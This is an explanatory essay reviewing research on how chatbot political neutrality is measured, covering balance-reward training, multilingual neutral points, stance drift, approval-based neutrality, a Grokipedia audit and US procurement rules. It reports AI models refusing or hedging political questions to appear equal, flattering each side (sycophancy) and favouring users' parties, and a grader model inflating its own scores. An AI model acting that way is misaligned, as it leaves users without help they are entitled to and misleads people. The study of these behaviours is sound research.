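Phan and colleagues used their scores to train a model as well as to test it. They rewarded Qwen3-14B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for good answers to about 1,000 prompts built from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half of the prompts asked for a one-sided answer, such as one about how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position is, and the model earned rewards for being helpful.

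The other half simply asked about a topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two sample answers under instructions to act as a secret left-wing or right-wing activist who appears neutral. A grader placed the trained model's answer on a five-point scale between the samples and also rated its substance:

reward = balance × substance

Balance scores 4 at the midpoint, 2 one step away and 1 at either end. Substance scores 3 if the answer reaches a real conclusion, 1 if it is noncommittal, and 0 if it only lists facts or makes no sense. A perfectly balanced but noncommittal answer gets 4 × 1 = 4, while one that leans slightly but reaches a conclusion gets 2 × 3 = 6. The balanced summary in the tenant example ends by saying that cities weigh the two effects differently, so it would get at most 4 points out of 12.

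The training worked well by the researchers' own measures. Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1, and both scores were higher than those of every commercial model they tested. Even-handedness on Anthropic's prompts, which the model had not trained on, rose from 82 to 98. The model's score for choices between policies moved towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0. The model also came closer to valuing the lives of people in different racial and political groups equally, in a test that estimates those values from forced choices.

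But the training relies on a midpoint, which comparing answers was meant to make unnecessary. It rewards the model for giving answers halfway between two samples, and the halfway point depends on how far each sample leans. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the samples are lopsided, the model will learn a lopsided idea of balance. They chose Gemini to write the samples after an audit in which more than half of GPT-5.5's left-wing and right-wing samples were nearly indistinguishable.

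Instructions alone had a more ambiguous effect than training. Anthropic gives Claude a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see. Its instructions on political fairness are to present a requested argument as the case its defenders would make, and to finish with opposing perspectives. When Phan and colleagues added these fairness instructions to Claude Opus 4.7, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent but Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent, so the average of the two barely changed.

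Much of this follows from how the answers are scored. Two answers that both end with the other side's view are more alike than two that don't, so the pair looks more consistent. The helpfulness grader marks down any answer that discusses opposing perspectives at length. Phan and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that volunteering such perspectives is a matter of style, largely independent of political consistency. If so, a lower helpfulness score that comes from following Anthropic's instructions is weak evidence that the model has become less fair.

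### A neutral point between a model's own two arguments

Amayuelas and colleagues also compared each model with itself. They measured where a model's responses to neutral prompts fall between its own arguments for a position and its arguments against it. They tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, or 2,464 combinations. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for the position, ten against it and ten in response to neutral prompts, about 74,000 passages in all.

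Software then turned each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its content. For every combination separately, a simple classifier learned to tell the ten passages for the position from the ten against it, and then scored the neutral ones:

s(x) = 2σ(x·β) − 1

Here x is the list of numbers representing a neutral passage, β is the set of weights the classifier has learned, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The score is close to +1 if the passage resembles the model's case for the position and close to −1 if it resembles the case against. The researchers did this with three programs for representing text, put the scores on a common scale and averaged them. The neutral point is the average over the ten neutral passages. Swapping the labels "for" and "against" would only flip the signs, so the method doesn't depend on which side is left or right.

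The neutral point depended on the language of the prompt. In all 11 models, neutral passages about public transport were closer to the case in favour for prompts in Chinese than for prompts in Portuguese, by 1.2 units on average. On most other topics the gap between those two languages shrank or reversed, so neither language moved neutral passages towards one side overall. The models shared much of this pattern, as the average result of ten models correlated at 0.61 with the eleventh's across languages and topics.

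Of all the variation in the scores, 88 per cent is among neutral passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic. The other 12 per cent comes from systematic differences, of which the language of the prompt accounts for 62 per cent, topic for 26 and model for 12. Amayuelas and colleagues' conclusion that language matters about five times as much as the choice of model is true only of these systematic differences.

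Those passages came from ten differently worded prompts, and the researchers attribute the variation to the wording. When they repeated the neutral part of the study for five models with nearly all the randomness switched off, the share hardly changed. Measurement error probably contributes too. Wording effects common to all the models explain at most 45 per cent of the variation within combinations. The classifier is also fairly weak on single passages. Given one passage for a position and one against, it ranks them correctly about 79 per cent of the time. Whether the variation comes from wording or measurement error, nobody can tell from one neutral answer where a model usually stands.

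Human raters agreed with the scores only roughly. Three raters, working in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian, judged how far each neutral passage leaned, without seeing its score. Their ratings of single passages correlated with the scores at 0.31 to 0.37, while the two English raters' ratings correlated with each other at 0.64. Averages over whole topics correlated more strongly with the scores, at 0.51 to 0.77. These results support the broad pattern but not claims about any one passage.

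The study also can't fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of the particular translation, because Claude Opus 4.7 translated the phrases in the prompts only once. Swapping one near-synonym for another within a language, such as "about" for "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model. A different translation would have to move the neutral point considerably more than a near-synonym does to explain the whole effect of language.

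### Weaker cases against than for

Amayuelas and colleagues also applied the even-handedness grading to 12,318 pairs of passages, one for a position and one against it. Their grader, Gemini 3 Flash, rated 14.5 per cent of the pairs uneven. The failures were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60 to 75 per cent of pairs passed. Uneven pairs favoured the "pro" side more than eleven times as often as the "con" side. The failures that the researchers checked by hand included answers that listed the arguments against a position and then rebutted each one.

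The models also hedged more when they argued against a position than when they argued for it, by an average of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 5. This hedge gap was positive for every model and in every language, ranging from 0.18 to 0.71 across languages. Even Mistral Large, which the grader found even-handed on 98.8 per cent of pairs, had a gap of 0.29. A model can therefore write the requested argument for each side and pass the test, but still sound less sure of one side.

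How many pairs fail depends heavily on the grader. Of the 2,419 pairs that three models graded, Gemini 3 Flash passed 85.9 per cent and GPT-5.4 mini passed 97.2 per cent. The researchers examined 12 of the pairs that only Gemini had failed and agreed with Gemini on 11. GPT-5.4 mini had passed answers that were long enough but didn't do what the user asked. The researchers rejected the third grader, Cohere's Command A, partly because it rated its own answers 12.9 points more even-handed than the other two graders did. All three still found problems on the same topics and in the same direction. The human raters checked only the neutral point, so the evidence for the even-handedness and hedging results comes from language models and the researchers' own reading.

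In this study, "pro" means support for whatever phrase the prompt names, such as "environmental policies", "national identity" or "defense operations", rather than a political direction. The left usually supports the first, and the right more often supports the other two. On the three worst topics, the favoured side does look like the left's in many countries, and Amayuelas and colleagues see a match with earlier findings in English. But the gap may also arise because some of the opposing requests are odd. For example, their templates can produce a request for a report opposing healthcare access, which hardly anyone opposes. A model may hedge such a report only because the request is hard to interpret.

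### When a model argues for someone else

People also use chatbots to put their own opinions into words, and a chatbot could treat the two sides unequally by conveying one side's opinions more faithfully. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this, though their models wrote new arguments instead of rewriting people's texts. They gave a model a proposition and one of five positions on it, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and had it write an argument for that position. The same model, with no memory of writing the argument, then read it and picked the position it expressed. They repeated this 100 times for each position on 112 propositions.

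Their main measure is the share of cases in which the position survives:

stance preservation rate = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) / 5

Here p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities that each of the five starting positions comes back unchanged, averaged over the propositions. A model that guessed at random would score 0.2. None of the nine models scored above 0.7 with the standard prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.593. Most of GPT-5.4's errors were exaggerations. Strong agreement came back unchanged 99.6 per cent of the time, but plain agreement did so only 14.7 per cent of the time and plain disagreement 13.6 per cent. The model usually read these back as strong agreement and strong disagreement.

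GPT-5.4 exaggerated the views of mild supporters and mild opponents about equally, so it would pass a test of equal treatment even though neither group would have got the argument they asked for. In Du Bois's terms, it mostly preserved the direction of the evaluation but not the positioning. Other models treated the two groups unequally. GPT-4.1, for example, preserved mild agreement 59.9 per cent of the time and mild disagreement 16.8 per cent of the time. This difference does not necessarily favour the left or the right, because which side agrees depends on the proposition.

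Because a model both wrote and read the arguments, we can't tell from these figures which step went wrong. Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on whether to abandon the use of AI. When the model was asked to agree mildly, most readers thought all 20 of its arguments disagreed, so the error was in the writing. When it was asked to disagree mildly, the readers saw mild disagreement but the model read the arguments as strong, so the error was in the reading. Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work as an impartial reviewer would, and giving it more time to reason, raised its overall rate to 0.775.

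### Equal caution and equal flattery

A model can treat both sides equally while helping neither. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, had the highest Sentiment Consistency of any model that Phan and colleagues tested without special training or instructions, at 48.6 per cent. It also had the lowest helpfulness, at 24.4. Phan and colleagues added the helpfulness score to catch such cases, and Anthropic reports refusals separately for a similar reason. Equal caution can also favour one side in practice. If a city has no rent cap and a chatbot writes weak arguments for and against one, landlords benefit because the law stays as they prefer it.

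Flattery is harder to detect, because a chatbot can flatter both sides equally. It could tell the tenant that a rent cap is long overdue and tell her landlord that a cap would be theft, with equal warmth and equally good evidence. Anthropic's grading would count that as even-handed. Phan and colleagues say that a model that adopts the slant of every prompt will score badly on Sentiment Consistency, because each of its answers is manipulative. But they instruct the grader to look for asymmetry between the two answers and to record no bias where the treatment is symmetrical, so a grader who followed the instructions literally would find no bias in a model that flattered both sides equally.

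Real chatbots show this habit slightly, and AI researchers call it sycophancy. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 Americans ask ChatGPT about the midterm elections. When ChatGPT could use its memory of earlier conversations, its answers leaned very slightly towards each person's party.

A tester can catch the flatterer with a different kind of pair, in which the tenant and the landlord ask the same question. A neutral chatbot should give them answers of much the same substance, whereas a flatterer's answers will differ. But a chatbot that sent both of them the sarcastic reply against the cap would also pass, because its answers would be identical. To detect a fixed slant like that, the tester has to ask the chatbot to argue each side. A tester who relies on comparison alone therefore needs both kinds of pair.

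### Who decides what counts as a counterpart

Comparing a model's answers to two requests makes sense only if the requests deserve equal treatment, and someone has to decide that they do. Phan and colleagues pair empathy, as a subject of the left, with logic, as a subject of the right. Many people on both sides would object to that division. A model that praises empathy more warmly than logic may also be following ordinary usage, since people usually praise empathy in warmer terms. Phan and colleagues also pair femininity with masculinity, and the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the far-right activist Nick Fuentes. Someone who thinks one of these men is much worse than the other will regard equally harsh criticism of both as favouring the worse one.

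Pairs of prompts for opposite claims about one subject avoid some of this trouble, because nobody has to find a counterpart to the Affordable Care Act. But the comparison is fair only if there is a good case on each side. When the evidence is stronger on one side, a model that reports it accurately will write a stronger argument for that side, and the grader may mark the pair as uneven. Axios mentions studies in which models that focus on factual accuracy appear biased for this reason. Restricting the test to contested questions helps, but someone has to judge which questions are contested.

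Testers who compare how a chatbot treats two sides don't have to locate the political centre, but they do have to choose fair pairs to compare. This is often easier, because people who disagree about the right level of rent can still agree that a case for a rent cap and a case against it should be equally well written. Choosing a fair pair is harder when the tester wants to compare the cap with a rival policy. The rival could be subsidies for builders, housing vouchers for tenants or no policy at all, and the same chatbot might look fair in one of these comparisons and biased in another.

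## The view that neutrality is what readers on both sides accept

A tester who compares a chatbot's answers has to decide which requests deserve equal treatment. Some researchers would rather let the people who disagree about a question judge the answers. They consider an answer neutral if readers on both sides accept it, and they say it takes a side if one group finds it much less acceptable than the other does.

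The case for this view is that taking a side, like being rude, is a social fact. A guest who accidentally insults the host can say they meant no insult, but the host and the other guests are better judges of whether the remark was rude. Du Bois's definition of stance as a public act also supports this view.

Readers also react to tone and implication. A landlord can notice that the loaded question about families having to leave blames him, even if he finds no argument in it. A tenant who gets the sarcastic reply will probably notice the mockery that a literal-minded grader would miss.

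In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw on mediation research for the idea that neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides. If that is its purpose, an answer that one side distrusts has failed, even if it looks fair to the person who designed the test.

### Ten thousand readers and 24 models

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 American readers which way chatbots lean. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and the readers compared the answers in pairs, making 180,126 judgements.

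*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), Stanford's account of the study, reports that readers saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. xAI's models had the second strongest, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. Readers' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

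One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from Alibaba responded that abolition "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. The response states an opinion, so readers predictably saw it as left-leaning. The overall figures therefore mix reactions to open opinions with reactions to tone and omission.

The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. Readers then saw less slant, rated the answers higher and trusted them more. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Google's neutral answer on the death penalty included strong arguments for both sides and a statement that the states remain divided. Harrison reports that neutral answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides".

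Hall described a later round, with models released by late summer 2025, in the essay *AI's Political Architecture*. Readers now rated Grok the most left-slanted of the major models, and Google's Gemini was the only one they didn't rate as noticeably left-slanted. Even Democrats saw a left slant in three of five models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers rated unslanted, which Hall takes as a sign that Americans don't want a chatbot that echoes them. But rating an answer "unslanted" and rating it "good" may be partly the same judgement, since Stray and colleagues later found that readers' ratings of an answer's fairness, bias and overall acceptability rise and fall together.

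A result of this kind describes a particular public at a particular time. At an event reported by the Hoover Institution, Westwood called political neutrality "a moving target" because perceived slant varies with the reader's ideology and the topic. The three researchers told Fox Business (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*) that they were measuring how users perceive models, not what companies intend.

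### Maximum equal approval

An answer can have no perceived slant and still be useless to everyone, as a refusal can be. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, had already proposed a standard that rules out most such answers, which he calls maximum equal approval. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) defines a neutral answer as one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side.

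Stray considered a simpler rule, that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's political views, but concluded that it matters whether the chatbot does so with good arguments or by leaving things out. In an experiment in early 2024, conversations with several models moved people of all political leanings towards voting for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, though nobody had told the models to persuade. For Stray, that shift alone doesn't prove bias. A company could train a model until the effect disappeared, but some people would have changed their minds for good reasons, and the model would have to hide those reasons or argue against them.

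Stray and colleagues put the definition into symbols. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval of an answer y. First, discard every answer that some other answer beats, meaning that the other answer pleases one side more and the other side at least as much. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier, P. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

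y* = the y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

The order of the two steps matters, because equal approval and high approval can conflict. Here are invented approval rates, in per cent, for four answers to the question about rent caps.

| Answer | Tenants | Landlords | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to discuss it | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Case for the cap only | 85 | 35 | 50 |
| Short summary of both sides | 70 | 62 | 8 |
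| Summary with more on landlords' costs | 57 | 63 | 6 |

A tester who looked only for equality would choose the refusal, which most people on both sides dislike. The frontier step removes the refusal because the short summary does better with both groups. Of the remaining answers, the summary with more on landlords' costs has the smallest gap, but it scores 13 points lower than the short summary among tenants and only one point higher among landlords. A tester who wanted to protect the less satisfied group would choose the short summary, because its lower score is 62, compared with 57 for the summary with more on landlords' costs.

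In theory the conflict goes away, because people can reword an answer in many small ways. Stray and colleagues therefore expect the true frontier to be roughly continuous, and a continuous frontier has exactly one point of equal approval. If no answer could win more approval from both groups than either summary does, that point lies at 62 or 63 per cent for each group. In practice, somebody has to write that answer before it can be tested, and a real test covers only a few answers.

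### What 7,434 people approved of

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 American issues that are mainly about values, such as abortion, carbon taxes and school vouchers. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for to strongly against, and collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all. Five of the eight were ordinary answers, one from each of five models. They had GPT-5.4 write the other three, one arguing for, one arguing against, and one giving each side a short paragraph and closing by acknowledging reasonable disagreement.

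The 7,434 participants each gave their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. They then rated seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (1). The table shows average approval over all 20 issues.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
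| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, ordinary answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 per cent of the issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than 15 per cent. On each side, people's approval of it was also less than a tenth lower than their approval of an answer arguing their own case, which is encouraging for companies that fear losing partisan users. However, the 2025 definition is based on the share of people who approve, and these scores are averages on a scale. Even the balanced answer averaged slightly below 0.75, the score that means "agree".

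Grok's results show why equal scores aren't enough. Its two scores are almost identical, but both are well below the balanced answer's, and Grok reached the frontier on only one issue in 20. Liberals preferred its answers on abortion and a universal basic income, and conservatives preferred them on deportation and taxing the wealthy, but these leans cancelled out in the average.

Some people also resent hearing the other side more than the average indicates. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for one arguing their side. On moving police funds to social services, liberals' approval was 14 per cent lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to the mere presence of the opposing case. One participant objected that there are "not two sides of this coin" after reading a balanced answer on school vouchers.

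Ratings of fairness are harder to interpret. When an answer covered both sides instead of arguing only for the participant's own, agreement that it was "fair" dropped by at most 2 per cent. People apparently found a one-sided case for their own view about as fair as a balanced account. A tester therefore learns little from asking only one side whether an answer is fair, and more from comparing the two sides' ratings.

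The standard also requires someone to define the sides. Stray and colleagues sorted people by their position on each issue rather than by party, which was sensible because views on labor unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to people's positions on the liberal–conservative axis. They still assumed two sides per issue. For issues with more, they suggest grouping people by opinion so that, if an answer has room for *k* positions, it includes the position of any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. An answer with room for four would include the view that builders should get subsidies instead of a rent cap if a quarter of the public held it. Because this rule allocates space by number of supporters, it would leave out a good argument that hardly anyone accepts.

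### Wikipedia's neutral point of view

Stray describes maximum equal approval as a way to quantify Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. The two differ in practice, because Wikipedia's policy gives writers rules about the text and doesn't require them to poll anyone.

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, turned the policy into eight requirements for an audit published in July 2026. A neutral article should:

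- present all significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion
- avoid taking sides
- use factual language that doesn't try to persuade
- keep facts and opinions apart
- avoid exaggerating fringe views
- avoid stating seriously contested claims as facts
- avoid judgemental language
- keep an even, impartial tone

These rules cover positioning as well as evaluation. The one-sided hedge breaks at least one of them, because it states as fact that a cap leaves fewer flats to rent. The rules also differ from Stray's standard in how they treat minorities. An article that presents viewpoints in proportion gives a small side a small share of the space, whereas maximum equal approval gives each side's approval equal weight, however few people are on it.

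In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues collected both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from around the world who had served in government. Four models (Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral) rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against its subject) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The researchers then compared the ratings with experts' scores for the ideology of each politician's party.

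The graders found bias in 39 per cent of their ratings of Grokipedia and 30 per cent of their ratings of Wikipedia. They differed greatly in strictness, but all four, including Grok, found Grokipedia more biased. Its articles favoured politicians from parties on the economic right, with ratings 0.22 points more favourable for a party one standard deviation further right than average. Support for LGBT equality was associated with ratings 0.10 points less favourable in Grokipedia and 0.08 points more favourable in Wikipedia.

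These effects are modest on a scale four points long, and no human readers checked the ratings. Vlahos and colleagues tested whether their Wikipedia-inspired definition had biased the result towards Wikipedia. When they deleted it from the instructions for 100 pairs of articles, 86 per cent of the ratings stayed the same. This answers the worry about favouritism, but suggests that the eight requirements had little effect and that the models mostly applied a notion of neutrality they already had.

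### What the American government requires

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets out two principles for the language models the American government buys. "Truth-seeking" means that models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that they must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

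That example is hard to reconcile with the idea of neutrality as something both sides accept, because whether employers should promote diversity, equity and inclusion is one of the 20 divisive issues in Stray and colleagues' study. Brookings also objects that the order counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological bias. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum telling agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

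Under the memorandum, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A tester can find that a model leans but can't tell from its answers whether anyone intended it to. Vought doesn't set a test or a pass mark. Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests, and the memorandum gives prompt pairs as an example.

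Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises this reliance on sellers' own tests and notes that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". The reporting channel gives readers a say, but it collects only complaints. If one party's supporters complain more readily, the seller will hear mostly from them.

The memorandum has been in force since 11 March 2026 and will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has since written its own contract language on AI. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir,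 Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of a draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". The agency issued the language on 1 October, ahead of formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives 19 October as its effective date. The Pentagon then issued guidance for its own buyers, as *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported on 23 October.

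From 1949 to 1987, the US Fairness Doctrine required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall recounts that critics said it led broadcasters to avoid such issues, because they feared having to give time to everyone. A chatbot maker worried about losing a federal contract could similarly train its model to refuse political questions. Such a model might satisfy the nonpartisan principle but do badly on maximum equal approval.

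### Whether any answer can be neutral

All these standards assume that neutrality is possible. Alexandra Jaffe, a linguistic anthropologist, argued in 2009 that neutrality is itself a stance, because people can't say something without taking a position towards it, and keeping their distance is one such position.

In the balanced summary, "Supporters say" and "Opponents say" present the chatbot as a reporter of other people's views. The summary treats the rent cap as a question on which reasonable people differ, and a tenant who thinks the answer is obvious will disagree with that. The participant who saw only one side to school vouchers made the same complaint. According to Harrison, Hall adds that neutral answers may reinforce the status quo, as equally cautious answers about a rent cap do in a city without one.

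Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, accept much of this. They argue that true neutrality is impossible because people disagree about what it is and because training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. But they quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and conclude that developers can still approximate it.

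They describe eight ways of doing so, at three levels. Some apply to a single answer, where a model can refuse to respond, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label a biased answer as biased. Others apply to everything one system produces, or to all the systems in use. At the widest level, individual chatbots could have politics, as newspapers do, provided that users had a range to choose from. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* compares the techniques' trade-offs in usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' freedom to find the information they want. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the framework, calls for research into which techniques developers use and which ones users value.

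Jaffe's argument and Fisher and colleagues' reply are compatible, but they have different consequences for measurement. If neutrality is a stance, no answer is a natural zero point, so a test that labels an answer "neutral" should also record whether the answer is detached, presents the question as open or is a refusal to discuss it. If neutrality comes in degrees, testers don't need a zero point. They can ask which of two answers is more neutral, much as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's readers compared answers in pairs. Testing the balance of a whole market of chatbots also requires a larger unit of measurement than one answer, and a chatbot that would fail on its own might be a useful part of a varied market.

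### When readers are wrong, hostile or unaware

Readers can be wrong about facts. Suppose most tenants believe that an earlier cap had no effect on the number of flats, but the city's records show that it did. A chatbot that mentions the records will lose approval among tenants, so leaving them out may bring it closer to equal approval. According to Harrison, Hall concedes that what users think is neutral may not be factually correct. The opposite failure is also possible, as when a user asked Gemini in February 2024 whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done society more harm, and it replied that this was for each individual to decide.

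Stray and colleagues make two replies. They apply their standard to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and not to questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They also expect readers to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would push models towards the truth. The first reply has limited force because, as they say, facts and values are hard to separate in most real disputes. The second works only when readers can tell that they are being misled, since neither side will mark an answer down for a false claim it doesn't recognise as false. Stray and colleagues leave the question to future experiments.

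Partisans also tend to see fair coverage as hostile. Stray and colleagues describe this "hostile media effect" as widely replicated. If both sides are equally suspicious, both approval rates fall and the gap between them stays about the same. But suppose landlords are harder to please, so that when the chatbot argues equally well for each side, 70 per cent of tenants approve and only 60 per cent of landlords do. To equalise the figures, the chatbot would have to strengthen the landlords' case or weaken the tenants', which would favour landlords because they take offence more easily.

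The hostile media effect can't explain everything in the perceived-slant study. It predicts that Democrats will see fair answers as tilted to the right, but they saw most models as tilted to the left. People who say that an answer favours their own side are probably reacting to something in the answer. The effect may still account for some of the extra slant that Republicans saw.

A slant that nobody notices is a more basic problem. If tenants and landlords both approve of the one-sided hedge, it is neutral by this standard, even if it leaves both groups slightly more doubtful about the cap. Supporters of the view could accept that result, since for them side-taking is whatever readers take it to be. But people who worry about chatbots swaying elections often worry about influence that users don't notice, which approval ratings can't detect.

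Ratings also don't show which words caused a reaction. The neutral answers in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study used words like "complex" and "careful" more often, but they also gave more arguments, and readers may have responded to either. If the words alone were enough, a company could improve its scores by adding "this is a complex issue" to a slanted answer. Written comments help a little. One of Stray and colleagues' participants thought Claude biased for calling a view on birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend". But most people can't explain their reactions so precisely, and the eight answers to each question differed in many words. To find out what a single hedge does, a tester would have to change only that hedge and show the two versions to different readers.

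## The view that taking a side is an act toward the issue and toward other speakers

The raters in the approval study read replies to questions that somebody else had asked. But the tenant has already said that somebody needs to rein in the landlords, so the chatbot's reply will sound to her like support, a rebuff or something in between. Linguists who study stance-taking regard this relation between speakers as part of taking a side. On their view, a chatbot can take a side through what it says about rent caps, how firmly it commits itself, and how it treats the opinion of the person who asked.

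### Why a reply needs its conversation

Englebretson began his 2007 volume by looking at how people use the word "stance" in ordinary life. They hardly use it. It turned up three times in about 249,000 words of recorded American speech, once during a judo class. From these three uses he drew five principles:

- A stance can be a physical posture, a personal attitude or a moral position.
- It is public, so other people can inspect and interpret it.
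- People build it together as they talk.
- It calls up a wider social or physical setting.
- It has consequences for the people involved.

Three examples are weak support for five principles, though he also looked for evidence in a British collection of nearly 98 million words, where "stance" occurs 1,835 times.

Du Bois's chapter in the same volume has better evidence that people build stances together. In one recording, an apprentice air traffic controller called Lance says, "I'm glad," because his trainer has just told him that there were no significant problems to discuss. In another, a man called Jeff says on the phone, "I'm so glad," because the woman he is talking to is having fun with a visiting friend. Someone who compared only the quoted words would miss these reasons and conclude that Jeff is a little happier than Lance. In a third recording, Melissa says, "I totally agree." She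 is agreeing to her mother's instruction to take her homework downstairs, which comes 29 lines earlier in the transcript.

Du Bois concludes that "no stance stands alone." To interpret one, a listener needs to know who is taking it, what it is about and which earlier stance it responds to. Someone testing a chatbot knows who is speaking and usually names the issue. The earlier stance would be in the user's message, but testers often write prompts that express no view. Such prompts make the replies easier to compare, but they give the chatbot no other speaker's view to side with.

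Other contributors to the volume give further reasons to read replies in context. As Palander-Collin (2008) explains in a review, Susan Hunston argues that evaluative meaning builds up over whole phrases rather than in single words. This is a problem for measuring slant by counting words, and Hunston combines such counts with close reading. Pentti Haddington studied British and American news interviews, in which interviewers design questions to put their guests in a difficult position. The guests often reply with "I don't think" and then repeat part of the question. A chatbot asked a hostile question is in a similar position, and a grader can learn something from which of the user's words it repeats.

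### What a single label leaves out

Suppose a tenant calls a rent cap the only way to save her neighbourhood, a landlord calls it theft, and a chatbot tells each of them, "A cap would probably help." The chatbot is agreeing with the tenant, though less strongly than she put it, and disagreeing with the landlord, but the label "for" would fit both replies.

Labelling instructions can lead labellers to mark a cautious stance as neutral. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), the instructions reserve "support" and "oppose" for stances that are explicit or strongly implied, so the labeller marks a text that leans gently toward a policy as "neutral". The labeller also records whether a text discusses the policy, so researchers can at least set aside irrelevant texts.

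*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) uses an adapted Political Compass to label a model's political leaning, and analyzes the model's rhetoric to find out how that leaning appears in style and storytelling. The rhetorical analysis adds information about how the model answers, but not about how it aligns with other speakers.

*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) comes closer, because it starts from politicians' social media posts. Models answer five direct questions about each post, on alignment, favourability, compatibility, agreement and support, and also write a reply to the post and a comment on it. This tests whether the same underlying stance appears in every format. A stance theorist wouldn't necessarily expect it to, since plenty of people who dislike a politician's post would still answer its author politely. A mismatch between the formats could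 mean the model is unstable, or that it responds differently to a politician than to a researcher.

Du Bois's theory suggests a cheap improvement. A tester who records the user's stance on the same scale as the reply's can calculate a rough gap between them:

gap = |e(reply) − e(user)|

Here e is the evaluation of the issue, from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly for). If the tenant is at +2, the landlord at −2 and "A cap would probably help" at +1, the gap is 1 for the tenant and 3 for the landlord. The calculation needs only one extra label for each prompt, but it misses sympathy that doesn't concern the cap itself, such as "You're right to be fed up."

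*Templated or fully Synthetic?* bases that label on whether a cooperative chatbot, simply doing what the prompt requests, would produce one-sided content. A request for counterarguments to one side counts as support for the other. "Tell me about the climate hoax" takes a side because of the word "hoax". A weary or emotional tone doesn't count by itself. The label therefore describes which way a prompt pushes the chatbot, which is not always the way the user leans. If a teacher tells a student to write an essay against immigration, the student's prompt gets the label "anti-immigration" whatever the student thinks.

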